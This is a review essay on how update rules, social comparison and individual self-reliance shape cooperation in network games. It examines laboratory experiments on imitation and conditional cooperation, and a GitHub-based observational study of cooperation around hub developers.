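Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Social comparison shapes the evolution of cooperation in structured populations*, return to the donation game, death-birth updating and weak selection, and use a computer search to find the mixture that is best for cooperation. Person i's fitness depends on

own payoff + λ_i × average payoff of i's neighbours

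Successful neighbours raise i's fitness when λ_i is positive and lower it when λ_i is negative. Xiong and colleagues interpret these effects as psychological responses to comparing oneself with others. In death-birth updating, however, i's fitness affects only how likely others are to copy i, so λ_i determines how much i's surroundings count when others choose whom to copy and has no effect on i's own decisions.

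If everyone has the same λ, above −1, their formula simplifies on a very large regular network without triangles to

(b/c)* = (d + λ)/(1 + λ)

With four neighbours, the threshold is 4 at λ = 0, 3 at λ = 0.5 and 7 at λ = −0.5. A cooperator makes its neighbours better off, so others are more likely to copy it if its neighbours' success also counts in its favour.

Xiong and colleagues then drew the λ values at random from distributions with a mean of zero. More spread raised the threshold on regular and small-world networks. On scale-free networks it lowered the threshold for two of the distributions and raised it for the other two. They conclude that the whole distribution matters, not only its mean, but their formula supports a narrower claim. Each λ_i enters the numerator and the denominator only as a term in a weighted sum, so spread has no effect of its own. On a fully symmetric network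 the weights are equal and only the mean counts. The means of the random samples deviated slightly from zero, and these deviations grew with the spread, which may account for much of the rise on regular networks. On scale-free networks the effect of one person's λ was roughly proportional to their number of neighbours, so the threshold depends on which values the hubs happen to receive.

The search looked for the λ values that gave the lowest critical ratio on three artificial networks and four networks from real data. It reduced the ratio from between 4.6 and 15.2 to less than 0.5 on all seven networks, and to zero on four of them. A ratio below 1 means that selection favours cooperation even when the benefit is smaller than the cost. On a large regular network, this is impossible if everyone has the same λ above −1, since (d + λ)/(1 + λ) always exceeds 1. It becomes possible when λ differs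 between people, because the search can raise λ where it strengthens the effect of the benefit and lower it where it strengthens the effect of the cost.

Positions on a network differ only a little in this respect, so the search needed very large values of λ to exploit these differences. The standard deviation of λ in the best configurations ranged from about 170 to 1,500. An individual with a λ of 1,000 gives their neighbours' average payoff a thousand times as much weight as their own. The formula is also reliable only if δ × λ is small, so selection would have to be far weaker than the usual δ = 0.01. Real populations are unlikely to resemble the best configurations, and Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not calibrate λ against behavioural data.

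### Selection strength, payoffs and starting states

Simulations can also show how much a result depends on its assumptions. Under weak selection, pairwise comparison never favours cooperation on a regular network. The replicator rule also compares a player with a single neighbour, yet in simulations by Cardillo and colleagues it sustained some cooperation on random networks up to T of about 1.2. Strong selection may explain the difference, but the game and the starting state also differ, and only simulations that change one of these at a time could separate their effects. When Danku and colleagues weakened selection alone in the snowdrift game, imitation beat best response in fewer cases, because copying mistakes break up clusters of cooperators but do little harm to a checkerboard pattern.

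On a lattice, summing payoffs instead of averaging them strengthens selection under pairwise comparison. It changes nothing under imitate-the-best, which depends only on how payoffs rank, or under the Moran rule, which depends only on their proportions. On networks with hubs, choosing sums over averages can reverse a result. Cardillo and colleagues summed payoffs, so their finding that cooperation survives on scale-free networks when rules compete may not hold for people who judge others by their average success.

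The starting state is the hardest difference to reconcile between the simulations and the theorems, which mostly follow a single cooperator among defectors. In the weak prisoner's dilemma on a lattice, a lone cooperator earns 0 and each of its neighbours earns T, so under imitate-the-best it defects after one round. Simulations that start with half the population cooperating can show that cooperation survives once it is common, but not how it became common. Among the conditional cooperators with a threshold of three, the starting state determines the outcome, because full cooperation and full defection both last once established.

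## Laboratory experiments on how people revise their choices

In laboratory experiments, people play games for money while researchers record every choice and then look for an update rule that would have produced those choices. Modelers instead start from a rule and work out its consequences.

Ideally, experiments would measure θ and s for each person, but neither can be observed directly. Someone who keeps cooperating may trust their own result, or may have copied a neighbour who also cooperates. A person shown the results of four neighbours may have looked at only one. Many experiments have therefore tested the more basic assumption that people copy successful neighbours at all.

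### Do people copy successful neighbours?

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, recruited 400 biology students at three German universities. The students played in groups of 16 on a 4 × 4 lattice that wrapped around at the edges, so everyone had four neighbours. In 15 groups the neighbours stayed the same for all 25 rounds, and in the other 10 the experimenters reshuffled them after every round. The students played a donation game with benefit b = 30 cents and cost c = 10 cents, plus a fixed 10 cents per neighbour so that nobody could lose money. After each round, players saw what their neighbours had done and earned.

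At the start, about 62 per cent of choices in the groups with fixed neighbours matched the imitate-the-best rule from the simulations. Because there are only two strategies, random choices would also match the rule half the time. In the model that Traulsen and colleagues fitted to the data, only 24 per cent of the first choices are imitation and the rest are random. The fitted share of matches rises to about 85 per cent by the last round, which would mean that about 70 per cent of choices are imitation.

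Much of this rise may be only apparent, because the most successful neighbour is nearly always a defector, so anyone who defects seems to be imitating. Grujić, Röhl and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, reanalysed the choices of the same 400 students and found that apparent imitation followed the level of defection almost exactly. They then kept each person's sequence of choices but assigned them random neighbours, and repeated this 10,000 times. Real neighbours produced slightly more apparent imitation than random ones, and the difference was statistically significant.

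In *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale*, Grujić, Fosco and colleagues (2010) placed 169 students in Madrid on a 13 × 13 lattice with eight neighbours each. More than 70 per cent of choices matched imitate-the-best, but about as many did when the researchers shuffled the students' positions. In a questionnaire afterwards, nobody reported having copied the best neighbour. Simulated players who followed that rule ended up with either no cooperation or nearly full cooperation, while the students' cooperation settled at about 20 per cent.

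Grujić and Lenaerts (2020), in *Do people imitate when making decisions?*, tested imitation more directly by changing what people could see. They had 144 people, mostly students in Brussels, play 50 rounds on 4 × 4 lattices with b = 5 and c = 1. Of these, 80 saw their neighbours' actions and earnings, and 64 saw only the actions. Cooperation fell from about 50 to about 30 per cent in both conditions, but people reacted differently to payoff differences. The regression that Grujić and Lenaerts report implies these chances of changing strategy:

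| | Neighbours' earnings hidden | Neighbours' earnings visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Equal payoffs** | 29% | 29% |
| **Neighbour earned 10 points more** | 35% | 44% |

This is the best evidence from the lattice experiments that people use their neighbours' payoffs, but it is less certain than the regression suggests. The regression treats every choice as independent, although each person made 50 choices and people in the same session influenced one another. There were only nine sessions. Grujić and Lenaerts also point out that seeing a neighbour earn more might provoke an emotional reaction instead of a decision to copy.

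Neighbours' payoffs have some influence on people's choices, so a typical θ in the copying formula is below 1. But people change strategy 29 per cent of the time when payoffs are equal, so a neighbour's higher payoff is not the main reason they change.

When payoffs do affect people's choices, they have a stronger effect than the theorems assume. Traulsen and colleagues fitted the pairwise-comparison formula and found an intensity of selection of 1.2 per euro. Most of the theory averages payoffs over neighbours and measures them in units of c. In this experiment, one such unit corresponds to a total of 40 cents, so δ is about 0.5. The same conversion gives a δ of about 0.26 for the people in Brussels who could see earnings. Simulations of weak selection commonly use 0.01. Traulsen and colleagues warn that results for weak selection may not always apply to behaviour like this. One such result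 is that any difference in θ between cooperators and defectors decides the outcome.

### Changes that imitation cannot explain

An imitator whose neighbours all share their strategy has no other strategy to copy. Traulsen and colleagues recorded 1,445 choices made in this situation. Defectors surrounded by defectors switched to cooperation 25 per cent of the time, and cooperators surrounded by cooperators switched to defection 28 per cent of the time, though the second figure comes from only 45 cases. No values of θ and s allow these switches. *The future of theoretical evolutionary game theory* notes that much of the theory concentrates on populations in which new strategies rarely appear.

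How people responded to their neighbours depended on what they themselves had just done. In the Madrid experiment, people who had cooperated were more likely to cooperate again if more of their neighbours had cooperated. People who had defected seldom started to cooperate, and were slightly less likely to do so if more of their neighbours had cooperated. Grujić and colleagues called this moody conditional cooperation. The later reanalysis found the same pattern among the German students, as did Grujić and Lenaerts in Brussels.

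Copying a random neighbour would explain only the cooperators' behaviour, because it predicts that defectors with more cooperating neighbours would switch to cooperation more often, whereas they switched less often. Aspiration learning would explain the behaviour of both groups. Cooperating neighbours raise a person's payoff whatever that person does, so they make both cooperators and defectors more content with their current choice. People may therefore be reacting to their own earnings rather than to other people.

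The groups with reshuffled neighbours could help separate these explanations, because returning a favour makes little sense if the person who did it has probably moved away. The evidence conflicts. In the German data, people responded the same way whether their neighbours were fixed or reshuffled, which is consistent with people reacting to their earnings. In Madrid, people who had cooperated did not respond positively to cooperating neighbours once reshuffling began, and Grujić and colleagues took this as evidence that people had been reciprocating. The Madrid students had already played 47 rounds with fixed neighbours, which gave them more reason to notice the difference.

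### Why the lattices did not help cooperation

Fixed neighbours made no lasting difference to cooperation in either experiment that tested them. Among the German students, about 70 per cent cooperated in the first round whether neighbours were fixed or reshuffled, and cooperation then fell similarly in both conditions. In Madrid, cooperation with fixed neighbours started above 50 per cent but ended near 20 per cent, while with reshuffled neighbours it stayed near 20 per cent throughout.

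Traulsen and colleagues attribute the network's lack of effect to spontaneous strategy changes, which break up clusters of cooperators before they can grow. In their simulations with the measured rate of random choice, fixed and reshuffled networks produced almost the same results. Aspiration learning would also make the network irrelevant, at least under weak selection.

A simpler reason is that the benefits were too small. The next table compares each experiment's benefit-to-cost ratio with the exact threshold for death-birth updating, the classical rule most favourable to cooperation. The Madrid game was a weak prisoner's dilemma, so the table gives the ratio at which a donation game would be equally favourable to cooperation under weak selection. The thresholds come from the formula for regular networks and do not appear in the articles.

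| Experiment | People per network | Neighbours | b/c | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traulsen and colleagues | 16 | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Grujić and colleagues, Madrid | 169 | 8 | 5.7 | 8.7 |
| Grujić and Lenaerts | 16 | 4 | 5 | 7 |

Grujić and Lenaerts deliberately chose a benefit-to-cost ratio, b/c, above the number of neighbours, d, and expected 45 to 60 per cent of choices to be cooperative. But the rule b/c > d holds only for very large networks. With 16 people and four neighbours each, b/c must exceed 7 under death-birth updating and about 14 under imitation updating. The low cooperation is not evidence against the theorems, because cooperators would not have had an advantage under them in any of these experiments. The experiments are more informative about the assumption that people imitate others.

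### Do people differ consistently?

The Madrid students played three games, with fixed neighbours in the first and last and reshuffled neighbours in the middle one. Grujić and colleagues sorted the students into five types. They classed a student as "mostly" cooperating or defecting if the student made that choice more than two thirds of the time, regardless of how many neighbours had cooperated.

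| Type | First game | Reshuffled game | Last game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperated | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Mostly cooperated | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Responded to neighbours | 125 | 92 | 91 |
| Mostly defected | 26 | 36 | 36 |
| Always defected | 15 | 38 | 33 |

Grujić and colleagues conclude that 25 to 45 per cent of people stuck almost entirely to one strategy. That figure includes the "mostly" types, who could still depart from their usual choice fairly often. The share of students who never changed their choice was 9 per cent in the first game and 23 per cent in the last.

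In the copying formula, these people would have a θ very close to 1, while most others would have a much lower one. But the same students played all three games, and the number who always defected more than doubled between the first and the last, so firmness was not a fixed trait. Firmness also varied between experiments. Only 11 of the 400 German students never changed, although they played fewer rounds and so had fewer opportunities to change.

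To see whether these differences affected cooperation, Grujić and colleagues simulated one population in which everyone followed the average response and another with the five types in their observed numbers. Both simulations predicted that cooperation would settle at 28 per cent in the first game. For the last game, the prediction was 22 per cent with the average response and 23 per cent with the five types. Individual differences were needed to explain why some people earned or cooperated much more than others, but they hardly changed the overall level of cooperation. The two simulations were partly bound to agree, because both used averages from the same data and everyone had the same number of neighbours.

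The people who held firm were mostly defectors. In the last Madrid game, 33 people always defected and six always cooperated, and all 11 of the German students who held firm were defectors. This is the opposite of Wang's suggestion that conscience might make cooperators slower to change. According to the formula that Traulsen and colleagues fitted, when a neighbour with the other strategy had earned exactly as much, cooperators changed about 66 per cent of the time and defectors about 48 per cent.

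However, these rates do not measure θ. Defection was common, so a cooperator usually had more defectors to copy than a defector had cooperators, and two people with the same θ would change at different rates. When all four neighbours had made the same choice as the player, the rates were 28 and 25 per cent, equal within the margin of error. The experiments therefore do not support the idea that cooperators have a higher θ, but they do not establish that defectors do.

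### How much information people look for

On the lattices, everyone received the same information whether they wanted it or not. Molleman, van den Berg and Weissing (2014), in *Consistent individual differences in human social learning strategies*, made people ask for it. They divided 128 people into groups of eight and had them play four games of 20 rounds each:

- **Best choice:** one option paid more on average, whatever the others did.
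- **Social dilemma:** cooperating was costly to the individual but good for the group.
- **Coordination:** it paid to do what most others did.
- **Evasion:** it paid to do what most others did not.

Before each decision, people could buy up to six pieces of information at a small cost. Each piece was one group member's last decision, last payoff or total payoff. In the social dilemma, people bought information before only 25 per cent of their decisions. In each game, about 20 per cent of people never bought any, while some others bought it before most decisions.

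People also differed in the information they requested. More than 80 per cent of the usual requests were either for six people's decisions or for the decisions and payoffs of three people. Most people strongly preferred one or the other, and many had the same preference in all four games. Compared with the numbers expected if each person's behaviour in one game were unrelated to their behaviour in the next, about six times as many people consistently focused on payoffs, and nearly three times as many consistently ignored them.

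This is close to a direct measurement of s, and the results do not fit the model well. The formula assumes that someone who revises consults at least one neighbour, but people in the social dilemma usually consulted nobody. It also assumes that people who look at a neighbour's strategy see that neighbour's payoff too. Someone who looks at six decisions and no payoffs has plenty of social information in the ordinary sense, but if they copy one of the six at random, they behave as if s = 1, because payoffs cannot affect whom they copy.

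In the formula, individuals also pick role models at random. In a learning task without a social dilemma, *Whom do we prefer to learn from in observational reinforcement learning?* reports a clear preference among participants for observing people who performed well. Participants with this preference relied more on imitation. If people choose whom to watch in this way, two people who consult the same number of neighbours may still learn quite different things.

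Learning styles last for at least a few weeks. Van den Berg, Molleman and Weissing (2015), in *Focus on the success of others leads to selfish behavior*, gave 200 people similar games in groups of five, with up to four pieces of information per decision. Of the 145 people who asked for information in all three social games, 92 focused on the same kind each time, 69 of them on decisions and 23 on payoffs. When 160 of the participants came back a month later, their earlier behaviour explained about 45 per cent of the variation in how much information they requested and in what kind. (Molleman and colleagues also report a follow-up with 200 people in groups of five and four pieces of information. It may be the same experiment, so it is safer not to count the two as separate confirmations.)

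### Where the differences come from

A style that lasts for a month could still be learned. Schultner, Molleman and Lindström (2025), in *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*, propose that people learn whether to follow others the same way they learn which food tastes good. In their model, a person gives a weight to each feature of an option, such as its colour or the number of people who chose it. These weights rise when the option turns out well and fall when it turns out badly. Someone who has often done well with the majority's choice will then follow majorities in new situations too.

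Six experiments with 1,941 people tested this model. In the first, 285 people repeatedly chose between two coloured squares while seeing what others had chosen. For some participants the majority usually chose the better square, and for the rest it usually chose the worse one. Then both squares changed colour, so what people had learned about the colours no longer helped. On the first choice after the change, 92 per cent of people who had seen a reliable majority followed it, compared with 30 per cent of those who had seen an unreliable one. A second experiment, with 244 people, showed other people's payoffs instead of their choices and had a similar result.

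Natural selection could favour this flexibility if people cannot know in advance whether others will be a good guide. Suppose most members of a population benefit from the same habits but a minority benefit from the opposite ones. The majority will learn to rely on others and the minority to rely on themselves, even if all were born with the same tendencies. A fixed tendency would do just as well if learning from others were reliably useful or reliably useless.

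In evolutionary models, θ_i and s_i may therefore change along with strategies. Treating them as fixed is still a fair approximation if they change much more slowly than strategies do, and the correlation over a month suggests that they often do. But the sudden reversals in Schultner and colleagues' experiments show that a short run of good or bad experiences can change them. Baxter's results on changing revision rates imply that firm hubs would then lose some of their influence.

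None of these experiments used a cooperation game, and it is unclear what people would learn from reward in one. In a social dilemma, copying the most successful person usually means defecting, which raises the copier's own payoff. Reward might therefore teach people to attend to payoffs and spread a learning style that is bad for the group.

### Do the differences change cooperation?

Van den Berg and colleagues tested the effect of learning style by sorting participants who returned after a month into new groups of five. Sixteen groups contained only people who had focused on others' decisions, eight contained only people who had focused on others' success, and eight were mixed. In the social dilemma, the decision-focused groups cooperated significantly more than the success-focused groups (P = 0.013) and earned more as a result. The mixed groups were in between.

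The two kinds of learner cooperated at almost the same rate in the first round (36 and 35 per cent), so the difference between them seems to have developed later, from how they used what they saw. Those who looked at payoffs tended to switch to whichever strategy had earned more, which was usually defection. Those who looked only at decisions were more likely to keep cooperating if others cooperated. After defecting, they returned to cooperation 35 per cent of the time, regardless of how many others had cooperated. A similar gap appeared when van den Berg and colleagues simulated simplified versions of these responses.

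The experimenters did not assign learning styles at random, so people who focus on success may also differ in other ways that emerge only after the first round. The sorting was also imperfect, because eight groups of five needed 40 people and only 23 had focused on success in all three social games. Less consistent people must have filled the remaining places, which probably made the measured difference smaller than the real one.

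These groups also had no network structure. Each member's payoff depended on everyone else in the group, so any two people whom a member compared affected each other's payoffs. The theory likewise predicts that paying attention to payoffs favours defectors in this case, because cooperators help all their rivals. The experiment does not show whether people who focus on success would also reduce cooperation on a large, sparse network.

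Mixing people who learn in different ways may harm cooperation more than having everyone use the same mix of rules. Molleman and colleagues simulated groups in which half the members always copied success and half always copied the majority, and compared them with groups in which everyone used each rule half the time. A new defector in a group of cooperators was more likely to take over when members used different rules. Those who copied success defected first, and those who copied the majority followed once cooperators were no longer the majority. Szolnoki and Danku found a similar contrast when they mixed update rules on lattices.

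### Separating one's own payoffs from others' decisions

In most experiments, people see both their own earnings and other people's choices. Cooperative partners raise a person's earnings, so it is hard to tell which of the two people respond to. Burton-Chellew and Guérin (2022), in *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation*, separated them by varying only what groups saw after each round. In Lausanne, 616 people played nine rounds of a public goods game in fixed groups of four. Players had 20 units per round and got back 0.4 for every unit they contributed, so contributing always reduced their own earnings.

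| Players saw | Groups | Fall in contributions per round, in percentage points | Groups with a significant decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 21 | 1.0 | 24% |
| Others' decisions | 53 | 1.9 | 36% |
| Own earnings | 40 | 3.6 | 70% |
| Both | 40 | 3.4 | 65% |

Contributions fell from 49 to 18 per cent when people saw only their own earnings, and from 47 to 29 per cent when they saw only others' decisions. Seeing others' decisions made no significant difference compared with seeing nothing. Showing people their earnings as well as others' decisions made contributions fall significantly faster, although it should have changed nothing for anyone who understood the game, since they could have calculated their earnings from those decisions.

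Burton-Chellew and Guérin conclude that many people contribute at first because they misunderstand the game, and stop when they learn from their earnings that contributing does not pay. Before the main game, 82 per cent of participants contributed something even when the other three players were computers and no other person could benefit. After it, only 25 per cent correctly said that the most profitable contribution in a single round does not depend on what others contribute.

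The players used this personal information to learn by trial and error, as in aspiration learning. They never saw others' payoffs, so they could not weigh those payoffs against their own, which is what θ describes in the copying formula. The result therefore supports the suspicion that moody conditional cooperation is partly a response to one's own earnings. It does not show that people ignore others' success when they can observe it, as they could in the lattice experiments and in the study by van den Berg and colleagues. It also does not rule out reciprocity in longer games, where people have more time to build trust.

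### Measuring θ, s and degree together

The theorems about hubs depend on how θ and s vary with the number of neighbours, and none of these experiments measured all three in the same people. The lattice experiments gave everyone the same number of neighbours and the same information. Molleman and colleagues measured how much information people wanted, but in groups without a network. Grujić and Lenaerts cite an experiment by Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues on uneven networks, where overall cooperation remained low. This does not show whether hubs revised their choices differently from everyone else.

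Research on learning in general has a similar gap. According to *Adaptive mechanisms of social and asocial learning in immersive collective foraging*, even recent studies that combine personal and social learning tend to assume fixed strategies or arbitrary mixtures of the two.

A suitable experiment could place people on a network where some have more neighbours than others, and let them buy information about each neighbour's decision and payoff separately. The purchases would measure s_i, and later choices could be used to estimate θ_i, provided that the formula also allowed for spontaneous changes. If the experimenters assigned positions at random, any relationship between θ_i and degree would be an effect of being well connected. The experiment would not show whether firm people attract more connections outside the laboratory, as Wang assumes in the growing networks.

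Collecting enough choices would be a serious obstacle. If someone keeps their strategy in about 70 per cent of 50 rounds, their true rate could easily be 13 percentage points higher or lower. Average differences between cooperators and defectors are easier to measure, but under weak selection even a gap of 0.01 in θ matters in a population of 100. Detecting a gap of one percentage point in how often cooperators and defectors keep their strategy would require roughly 33,000 choices from each, even if every choice were independent. Traulsen and colleagues had 5,760 in total from their groups with fixed neighbours.

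## Observational evidence from software collaboration on GitHub

Wang tests the prediction that cooperation does best when hubs rely more on themselves and have more social information, using public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store software and work on it together. Wang estimates each person's θ, s and number of neighbours from these records. Each project has a repository, which belongs to a person or an organisation. Anyone can offer a change to a public repository by submitting a pull request, which the project's maintainers accept or reject.

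### How θ, s and cooperation were measured

The records cover eight days. Wang used the first seven, ending on 11 February 2025, to build a network of 464,853 people and 1,989,883 collaboration links, an average of about 8.6 links per person. The 5 per cent of people with the most links (23,243 people) count as hubs. The data on s and cooperation come from the next day, Wednesday 12 February.

| | In the model | On GitHub |
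|---|---|---|
| **s** | Neighbours consulted at one revision | Direct collaborators whom a person observed that day, by starring (bookmarking) other people's repositories or reviewing pull requests |
| **θ** | Weight on one's own payoff | Average of two scores from the first seven days: how consistently a person behaved across different owners' repositories, and how often they rejected outsiders' pull requests |
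| **Cooperation** | Paying c to give each neighbour b | Work that day on repositories the person does not own |

The rejection score uses shrinkage, which pulls rates based on few cases towards a typical value. Cooperation around a hub is the average cooperation rate of its neighbours.

Many repositories belong to companies, so this definition of cooperation includes paid work on an employer's software, but it excludes improvements people make to their own free software, even if thousands of others use it.

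### Cooperation around four kinds of hub

Wang divided the hubs into four groups and found these levels of cooperation among their neighbours:

| | Hub observed no collaborators | Hub observed at least one |
|---|---|---|
| **Low θ** | 0.327 | 0.444 |
| **High θ** | 0.375 | 0.544 |

As the hub's θ increased, cooperation among its neighbours first fell and then rose. Wang interprets this as the pattern the theory predicts, in which raising the hubs' θ first makes cooperation harder and then easier.

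Wang also ran regressions that compared hubs within the same owner's repositories and adjusted for their number of links and recent activity. A higher θ still went with more cooperative neighbours, but s no longer had a clear effect. With a three-day observation period, more hubs had observed a collaborator, but the estimate for s was still imprecise, while the one for θ stayed large and stable. Wang calls observation an enabling condition for cooperation, but the estimate for s is too imprecise to show whether observation is an enabling condition or has no effect.

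In the table, observing a collaborator makes a larger difference (0.12 to 0.17) than having a high θ (0.05 to 0.10). Only the smaller difference held after the adjustments, so the larger one probably reflects how busy the hubs or their organisations were. Some of it may also come from how the variables were measured, because when a hub reviews a colleague's pull request on the day it arrives, the hub counts as having observed a collaborator and the colleague's work counts as cooperation.

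### From a threshold to a neighbourhood

The theoretical curve plots the critical ratio for separate populations, in each of which all hubs have the same θ. The GitHub curve instead compares hubs within one population by how much their neighbours cooperate. Even if firm hubs lower a population's critical ratio, the firmest hubs need not have the most cooperative neighbours.

For individual hubs, however, the theory suggests that firmness makes a hub influential whichever strategy it has. Firm hubs that cooperate should therefore have unusually cooperative neighbours, and firm hubs that defect should have unusually uncooperative ones. The four groups mix cooperating and defecting hubs. Separating hubs by their own behaviour would be a sharper test, and could be done with the same records.

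The data also do not show whether strategies spread, because Wang does not track who started or stopped cooperating. Someone who did nothing for other people's projects on one Wednesday may be a defector, but may also have been ill or busy. Wang does not record what anyone gained from cooperating either, so we cannot tell whether the benefits were above the critical ratio, or whether people copied successful collaborators at all.

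Most people in the data had s = 0, a value the model does not allow. Some of them may not have reconsidered anything that day. Others may have read a collaborator's code without starring or reviewing it, which the measure did not count.

### What rejecting a pull request measures

In the model, θ affects whether people change their own behaviour. A maintainer who rejects a pull request is instead deciding whether to accept someone else's work. The donation game has no equivalent decision, because nobody in it can refuse a benefit.

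Maintainers also reject pull requests for many reasons. *Mind the Gap* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,000 rejected pull requests from people who maintained their own versions of a project. About 25 per cent duplicated other work or came too late, 24 per cent broke the project's procedures, and 17 per cent conflicted with the maintainers' plans. Only the last reason resembles firmness. Ten repositories accounted for half of all the rejections, which suggests that local rules matter a lot. Shamsolhodaei, in *Not All Pull Request Rejections Are The Same*, distinguished twelve kinds of reason and found that they had different predictors. Two maintainers with the same rejection rate may therefore be rejecting pull requests for very different reasons.

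A high rejection rate may simply mean that a project is established. Tsay, Dabbish and Herbsleb (2014), in *Influence of Social and Technical Factors for Evaluating Contribution in GitHub*, analysed 659,501 pull requests to 12,482 projects. The odds of acceptance fell by 18 per cent for each standard deviation increase in a project's age and by 35 per cent for each standard deviation increase in its popularity, both on logarithmic scales. Popular projects are also likely to attract people who regularly work on code they don't own. The maintainers of these projects could then have both a high θ and cooperative neighbours without influencing anyone.

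Wang's regressions partly address this objection, because comparing hubs within the same owner's repositories removes many differences between projects, although one owner can have both old and new projects. *Pull Request Decision Explained* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) provides stronger evidence against it. Across 3.3 million pull requests, project characteristics, including workload, accounted for only about 1 per cent of the variance that the model explained, compared with 52 per cent for characteristics of the developers and 46 per cent for those of the pull request. The model also gave each project its own baseline, so the 1 per cent excludes lasting differences between projects that the measured characteristics did not capture. A maintainer's rejection rate over seven days may therefore depend heavily on who happened to submit what, which would make it no better a measure of self-reliance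 than if it depended on the project.

The way θ was calculated could produce the dip and rise. Shrinkage moves maintainers who received few pull requests towards the middle of the rejection scale, so those at either end must have received many. These requests came from outsiders working on repositories they did not own. If pull requests count as collaboration links, these outsiders are also the maintainer's neighbours. Cooperation would then be higher around hubs at both ends of the scale than around those in the middle, even if hubs had no influence. The other half of the θ score would blur this pattern. Comparing hubs that received similar numbers of pull requests would show whether this effect matters.

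Cause and effect could also run the other way, since a maintainer with plenty of willing collaborators can afford to turn outsiders away.

Newer data would complicate the measure further, because AI coding agents now submit pull requests. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) identifies seven reasons for rejection that appeared only with agents' pull requests, including a lack of confidence in AI. About two thirds of the rejections in its sample had no clear feedback, so it would often be hard to separate distrust of AI from other reasons.

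### Influence or similarity

Even with a perfect measure of θ, it would be hard to tell whether hubs influence their neighbours, because similar people tend to form links with each other (homophily). For example, a strong commitment to open-source software might make people behave consistently, contribute to other people's projects and seek out others who do the same. Firm hubs would then have cooperative neighbours even if no one copied anyone else.

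Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, proved that observational data cannot separate homophily from contagion without strong further assumptions. If a hidden trait affects both whom people link to and how they behave, a hub's trait is correlated with its neighbour's, so the hub's behaviour predicts the neighbour's even if neither influences the other. Adjusting for measured characteristics solves the problem only if they capture either everything about the hidden trait that affects behaviour or everything about it that affects links.

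Homophily is a realistic concern on GitHub. *Diversity of Skills and Collective Intelligence in GitHub* (Celińska-Kopczyńska, 2021) grouped 1.9 million users by characteristics and found that links based on coding mostly joined similar users. Links based on exchanging information, such as comments, more often joined users with different skills.

Neighbours may also behave alike because they share the same circumstances, which *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) treats as a separate source of error. A team about to release new software may reject outside changes and work long hours on shared code in the same week. Comparing hubs within one organisation controls for whatever affects the whole organisation, but not for a deadline that affects only one team.

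Chance is another possible explanation. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people who belonged to one of two types, linked mostly to their own type, and copied the choices of random neighbours. Apart from rare copying errors, this is neutral drift. A person's type had no effect on their choices, yet it became a statistically significant predictor of them, and the direction of the association reversed within a single run. If firm hubs are concentrated in certain parts of the GitHub network, drift alone could surround them with cooperators on a particular day.

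Ordinary significance tests do not account for this. *Network Dependence Can Lead to Spurious Associations and Invalid Inference* (2019) shows that two unrelated variables can appear associated if linked people tend to have similar values of each. Hubs can also share neighbours, so the 23,243 hubs provide fewer than 23,243 independent observations. Repeating the analysis months apart would be a better check than extending it from one day to three, because the pattern of cooperation may hardly change in three days.

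The errors can be large. In *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, Eckles and Bakshy (2017) used data from a Facebook experiment that hid some friends' posts of web links at random to measure how much seeing a friend's post affected sharing. Simple observational estimates overstated the effect by 320 per cent. Adjusting for common variables such as demographics helped little, but adjusting for closely related past behaviour removed 91 per cent of the error. The equivalent on GitHub would be to adjust for how much each neighbour had worked on other people's repositories before linking to the hub. Wang's adjustments for links and recent activity are much cruder.

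### A study that would test the model

A better study would follow the same people long enough to see them change. About 100 independent weekly observations per person would give a margin of error of roughly 9 points, compared with 13 points from 50 laboratory rounds. Researchers would also need to know each person's costs and gains from contributing, and which of those gains collaborators could see. Without data on these payoffs, they could not tell selection from neutral drift, because firm hubs spread their strategies under both.

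The study would also need changes in what people can see that do not depend on their own choices. GitHub made such a change in May 2016, when it removed, without warning, the profile counters showing how many days in a row a developer had contributed. Moldon, Strohmaier and Wachs (2020), in *How Gamification Affects Software Developers*, reasoned that the similarity between linked developers' streaks should remain if it came only from homophily, but weaken if they had been imitating each other's visible streaks. A year later, the correlation between linked developers had fallen by about half for streaks of at least 32 days and by 30 per cent for those of at least 15 days, but not for those of at least 8 days. This suggests some imitation of long streaks. But the counters disappeared for everyone at once, so other changes during the year may have contributed to the fall.

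A platform could avoid that problem by hiding news of some collaborators' contributions from randomly chosen developers, much as in the Facebook experiment. The experimenters would have to decide whether to hide the same collaborators for months or a new random set each week, because in theory only a lasting and unequal restriction changes who is influential.

Experimenters cannot assign firmness at random, but they could measure θ first and then pay a random selection of hubs to work on other people's projects for a few months. According to the model, firm hubs should continue this work longer after the payments end, and more of their neighbours should start cooperating. If homophily is the whole explanation, the neighbours of paid and unpaid hubs should behave alike. The selected hubs should share as few neighbours as possible, so that one hub's influence does not affect another's results.

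These experiments would test what happens around a hub, but the theory's main prediction concerns whole populations. Testing that prediction would require comparing many communities that differ in how steeply θ rises with the number of neighbours. GitHub has enough projects for this, but they are not fully separate populations, because about 30 per cent of contributors in Tsay and colleagues' data were active in more than one project.
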